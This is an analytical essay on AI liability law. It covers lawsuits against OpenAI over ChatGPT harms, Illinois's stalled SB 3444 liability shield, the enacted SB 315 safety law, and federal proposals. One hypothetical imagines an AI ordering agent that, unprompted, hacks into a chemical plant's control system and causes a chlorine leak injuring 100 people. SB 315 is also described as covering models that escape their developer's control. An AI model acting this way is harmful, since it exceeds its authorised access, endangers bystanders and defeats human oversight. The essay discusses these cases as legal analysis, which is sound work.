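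By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One of the later lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The coordinated cases were still undecided on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described his father's part in them.

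Judges have made smaller decisions in other cases. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge found a related case pending in state court was not reason enough to stop one lawsuit. In April 2026 another judge kept a man's ChatGPT account blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that OpenAI had to give her lawyers his chat logs. Her requests set his privacy against her safety, and the judge ruled on them within days.

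The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Rinkerman (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite its app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. As with Elon Musk's remarks about Autopilot, plaintiffs can check statements meant to reassure the public against the facts.

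### Whether the public reasoning changed liability

OpenAI had the power to change how ChatGPT responded to a suicidal teenager, and the court has yet to decide whether it breached a legal duty to Adam. Altman raised the conflict of principles himself, three weeks after the lawsuit, and OpenAI chose the members of its council. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) counted three company posts about teenagers in two weeks. The timing suggests the company wanted to answer public criticism, but it does not show that the posts weakened the Raines' claims.

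Of the rulings described here, only the order about the blocked ChatGPT account involved a conflict between privacy and safety. It favoured the plaintiff, and there is no sign that Altman's post influenced it. Nothing connects the Character.AI settlement to the post either, since that case involved other companies, whose lawyers relied on free speech arguments.

Two California bills on chatbots were before the governor, Gavin Newsom, when Altman's post appeared. In October 2025 he signed one that requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users of companion chatbots, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. He vetoed the other, which would have allowed children to use such chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. His reason was that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

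Newsom's veto is the best candidate for a case in which talk of trade-offs defeated a rule. But he was weighing the benefits of AI for young people, which is a different argument from Altman's, and trade groups had lobbied against the bill. Lobbying, including OpenAI's on the liability bills in Illinois, influences the law more directly than a blog post about principles.

Outsiders cannot directly enforce Altman's principles or the council's advice, though a state could sue over a specific false promise. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's public reasoning has not replaced legal liability. That could change at trial, where OpenAI may argue that the benefits of ChatGPT's design outweighed its risks. If a jury agrees, an argument about values will have defeated a victim's claim, but only after the Raines' lawyers have had the chance to question the company's engineers under oath.

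## Illinois: a proposed liability shield for companies that publish safety documents

In the first week of February 2026, Illinois state senators filed three bills about harm from AI. One set out how people could sue the developers of defective AI products. Another required large developers to write and follow safety plans. The third, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for certain disasters, including ones they carelessly caused, if they had published two safety documents. Lawyers call this kind of conditional protection a *safe harbour*.

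OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 but disowned the liability shield in May, and the bill stalled. In July Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which makes safety documents and annual audits compulsory and leaves injured people free to sue.

### What SB 3444 would have protected

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would apply to anyone who has trained a *frontier model*, meaning a model that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing to train. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta among the companies the bill would cover.

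The shield covered only *critical harms*. A critical harm is one that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled" and that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. It also has to result from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

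A developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety and security protocol, and adhered to it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the shield would have protected a company that was only negligent, such as one that failed to look for the risk. It would also have blocked strict product liability claims.

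The protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but the tests and thresholds did not have to be good. The developer had to describe "whether and how" it used outside assessors, so it could comply by writing that it used none. It could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

The second condition was stricter than many readers would have realised, because the synopsis at the head of the bill and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) both omit the duty to adhere to the protocol. A company that promised a week of tests and ran them for two days would have lost its protection. But this gave companies a reason to promise little, and the duty ended when the model was released. A developer that ran its own model had to describe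 how it would monitor for critical harm, but its protection did not depend on carrying out that monitoring.

A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models.

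### Ninety-nine injuries and one hundred

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that handles orders for chemical suppliers. The company runs the two days of tests its protocol calls for and publishes both documents. A reasonable developer would have tested longer and found that the agent sometimes breaks into other firms' computers to get information. Nobody at the company knows this. After the release, the agent breaks into a chemical plant's control system without anyone telling it to and causes a chlorine gas leak.

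Assume that each seriously injured person has losses of $500,000, that the leak does little damage to property, and that the victims can prove negligence.

| What the developer owes | 99 people injured | 100 people injured |
|---|---|---|
| Under ordinary negligence law | $49.5 million | $50 million |
| Under SB 3444 | $49.5 million | Nothing |

The hundredth injury would thus save the company $49.5 million. This follows from the bill's wording because the definition starts at 100 people, the agent acted on its own, and breaking into a computer system is a crime. Small changes to the facts would change the result.

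| Change to the example | Would the shield apply? |
|---|---|
| 99 people are injured and the leak also causes $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| 100 people are hurt, but one of them only slightly | No |
| 100 people are injured, and the company had skipped one of its two days of tests | No, because it did not adhere to its protocol |
| 100 people are injured, and a manager had ignored an engineer's warning about break-ins | Probably not, because a court may find this reckless |
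| 100 people are injured because the plant's staff followed bad advice from the agent | Probably not, because people made the decision and there was no weapon |

SB 3444 did not require the 100 injuries to come from a single incident. If the agent caused one leak that injured 60 people in March and another that injured 40 in June, the company could argue that the second leak extended the shield to the first group's claims. A judge might well reject that reading. The shield would not have covered a lawsuit over one death, like the Raines' case against OpenAI, unless a court accepted such an argument.

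The shield also covered only developers. The chemical supplier that used the agent could still have been sued, although it knew much less about the agent than the company that built it. If the supplier could not pay $50 million, the victims would have borne the rest of the loss.

### OpenAI's support and its reversal

Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes Wired's report that OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI labs liable. According to the report, several policy experts considered SB 3444 more extreme than bills OpenAI had supported before. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for the bill. She warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead towards a federal system. A spokesperson said the company supported approaches that reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

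These arguments support shared safety rules, but they do not justify excusing a careless company from paying the people it injured. A state can copy another state's safety rules without changing its own negligence law.

Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official, Cesar Fernandez, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly). That bill would have prohibited large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also have required large chatbot providers to plan for risks to children. According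 to the official summary in *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), it provided for outside audits and civil penalties.

By the middle of April, the sponsor of SB 3444, Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief", PPC Land reports. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported SB 3261, said 90 per cent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the poll question did not mention that companies would have to publish anything in return, so the figure probably overstates opposition to SB 3444.

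In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards coordinated safety rules without commenting on the safe harbour, and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

This explanation is inconsistent with the terms of SB 3444, which contained almost nothing to support apart from the liability shield. Developers would have had to publish a protocol or a report only if they wanted the shield, so one that did not want it could have ignored the bill.

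Transformer also reports that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI had asked for a different kind of safe harbour in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, which *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) criticises at length. The company wanted California to exempt developers from its safety rules if they followed federal or international frameworks. SB 3444 accepted the same two kinds of framework as a substitute for its own conditions. This similarity makes Cunningham's description more believable, but it does not show who wrote the clause on victims' claims.

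Shakeel Hashim of Transformer suggests that OpenAI may have started taking the risks more seriously, or that its head of public affairs was "simply reading the room". The timing slightly favors the second explanation, because the company disowned the shield only after the sponsor had said it would probably not survive.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a new version of the bill Anthropic had backed. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The next day the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the committee that assigns bills, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote on it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

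### What SB 315 requires

The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its main duties on companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risks* and comply with it. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

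A company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally. It must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law also protects employees who report dangers, and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

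Illinois is the first state to require an annual outside audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

Opponents quoted in SCETV's *Illinois lawmakers pass legislation on AI regulation, insurance rates* complained that standards for such audits do not exist yet. This is a fair practical objection, because an auditor without an agreed standard has to rely heavily on its own judgement. The 2028 start date gives the state and the industry some time to develop standards.

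Even a good audit checks only whether the company has a framework that covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it. SB 315 does not say how much risk is too much. SB 3261 did set a limit by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but SB 315 contains neither that ban nor the duties to protect children from chatbots. A company can therefore meet the bill's requirements even if its framework tolerates a great deal of risk, which was also a weakness of SB 3444.

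The penalties are modest too. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, those caps equal 0.2 per cent and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, far below the 7 per cent that the EU's AI Act allows.

The main difference from SB 3444 is that the new duties in SB 315 "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (section 30). The victims of the chlorine leak could therefore sue for negligence whether there were 99 or 100 of them. But SB 315 creates no *private right of action*, so they could not sue merely because the company had violated it.

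Victims might still be able to use a violation of SB 315 in a negligence case. Illinois courts generally accept the breach of a safety law as initial evidence of negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A company would probably reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill, and a court would have to decide.

The audits could also help victims. If a published report described a departure from the company's framework, their lawyers would know what to ask for. The company has to keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. SB 315 exempts that version from public records requests to the state, but it does not prevent a judge from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

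### Arguments for and against safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours can rightly point out that liability punishes companies for candour. What a company writes about a risk can become evidence against it, as with the advice of ethics boards and OpenAI's Model Spec. A company would have less to fear from writing a frank assessment if publishing one reduced its liability.

The second argument concerns insurance. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such record exists for disasters caused by AI systems. They may refuse to cover a risk with no upper limit, and smaller developers may be unable to operate without cover. If a law limits what a company can owe, the company's greatest possible loss is predictable and an insurer can price it.

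Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and in return the law limits their total liability. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. People affected by the accident could seek compensation from these pools, whereas SB 3444 provided no fund and required no insurance.

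The insurance argument therefore supports capping liability while requiring companies to carry insurance, but not SB 3444, because a company that owes nothing for a negligent disaster has little reason to insure against one. Victims would have borne the risk themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", proposed requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to find out how large the risks are.

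Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. Scientists broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, so regulators can enforce strict safety rules while the law limits compensation. There is no such agreement about AI, and Weil thinks the government would be giving up on reducing the largest risks if it took them over without comparable rules.

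There is also an economic argument that liability does little to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. If a precaution costing $30 million would remove the whole risk, it would be well worth the cost to society, but the developer would expect to save money by not taking it.

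This is a good reason to have safety rules as well as liability, but not to abolish liability. Under a complete shield, the developer's expected loss would fall from $10 million to nothing, and even a $1 million precaution would no longer pay for itself. In practice, a company would also worry about its reputation and about losing the shield if a court found it reckless.

The main objection to SB 3444 is that a company can publish a safety document without taking care. A developer with a short list of easy tests could describe them accurately, pass them and qualify for the same protection as one that spent a year looking for problems. The careful developer might even be worse off. If its tests revealed a danger that it failed to fix completely, victims could argue that it had knowingly ignored the risk, while a developer that never looked would not have known about the danger.

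Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to basing liability on fault. She told Fortune that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind. American courts apply strict liability to some of these activities, such as blasting with explosives. They have not settled whether releasing an advanced AI model is one of them, but SB 3444 would have prevented victims of the critical harms it covers from arguing that strict liability should apply.

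A better safe harbour would make protection depend on the quality of a company's safety work. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. The company has to prove this, and a court can examine what it actually did. An AI law could let developers use a favourable independent audit as evidence of reasonable care, while victims could still show that the audit had missed something. Developers would get some reward for openness, but less certainty than OpenAI's preferred bill would have given them.

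### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no law on who pays for an AI disaster when Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, presented a draft called the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and covers harm caused by the developers' agents.

Third parties are people outside the deal between a developer and its customer, like those living near the chemical plant. They often have the weakest position under existing law. They never agreed to the developer's terms, but they have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to strangers. American courts are especially reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. A shop that loses a week's sales because someone else's agent crashed its website may get nothing, even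 if the developer was careless.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in design or to give adequate warnings. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, had filed a similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). That was the first of the three February bills, and SB 315 contains none of its provisions on lawsuits.

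Under a duty of reasonable care, unlike under SB 3444, publishing safety documents would not shield a developer from liability. The documents would help a court decide how careful the developer had been. The developer would have less certainty, because a jury could decide years later that its tests had been inadequate.

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and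 promised to rewrite it.

The clause on state laws could matter more to injured people than anything else in the draft, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal medical device law blocked a patient's state-law claims over a burst heart catheter because regulators had approved its design. A year later, the court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue a drug company, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. The two laws were worded differently. If Congress worded the clause broadly enough, a federal AI law could therefore shield developers from many victims' claims without mentioning liability.

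Anthropic's critics have not shown that it intended this, and the company had opposed OpenAI's shield six months earlier. But that opposition does not excuse a vague clause in its own draft, just as OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 does not excuse its support for SB 3444. Readers can compare the final bills by checking whether they explicitly preserve injured people's claims, as section 30 does in Illinois.

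### What the bills did to liability

The companies that train frontier models have the most power to prevent the disasters these bills describe. Ordinary law requires them to take reasonable care, although courts have not settled how far that duty extends to strangers. Illinois's SB 3444 would have blocked many future victims' claims, but it stalled and did not change existing law.

The attempt also differed from dilemma framing, because OpenAI argued for consistent rules rather than claiming that society had yet to decide who should answer for an AI disaster. The bill offered companies protection in return for publishing safety documents. This is close to ethics washing, but unusual in that the documents would have reduced liability by law, whatever jurors or regulators thought of them.

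Unsettled ethical questions did not delay SB 315 either. It became law five months after its first version, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi and colleagues. At the signing, Edly-Allen said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Public concern about AI's dangers helped lead to binding regulation that the attorney general can enforce, and victims can still bring the same claims as before.

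SB 315 did drop SB 3261's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk. No known statement by a legislator explains the omission, and nothing connects it to a debate about ethics. CNHI reports that legislators modelled SB 315 on the laws of California and New York, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to create a national standard this way. Tolomia cites figures showing that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on lobbying the federal government between January and September 2025. That federal spending covered many subjects and is not evidence of who removed the ban in Illinois, but lobbying is a better-supported explanation than any public argument about values.
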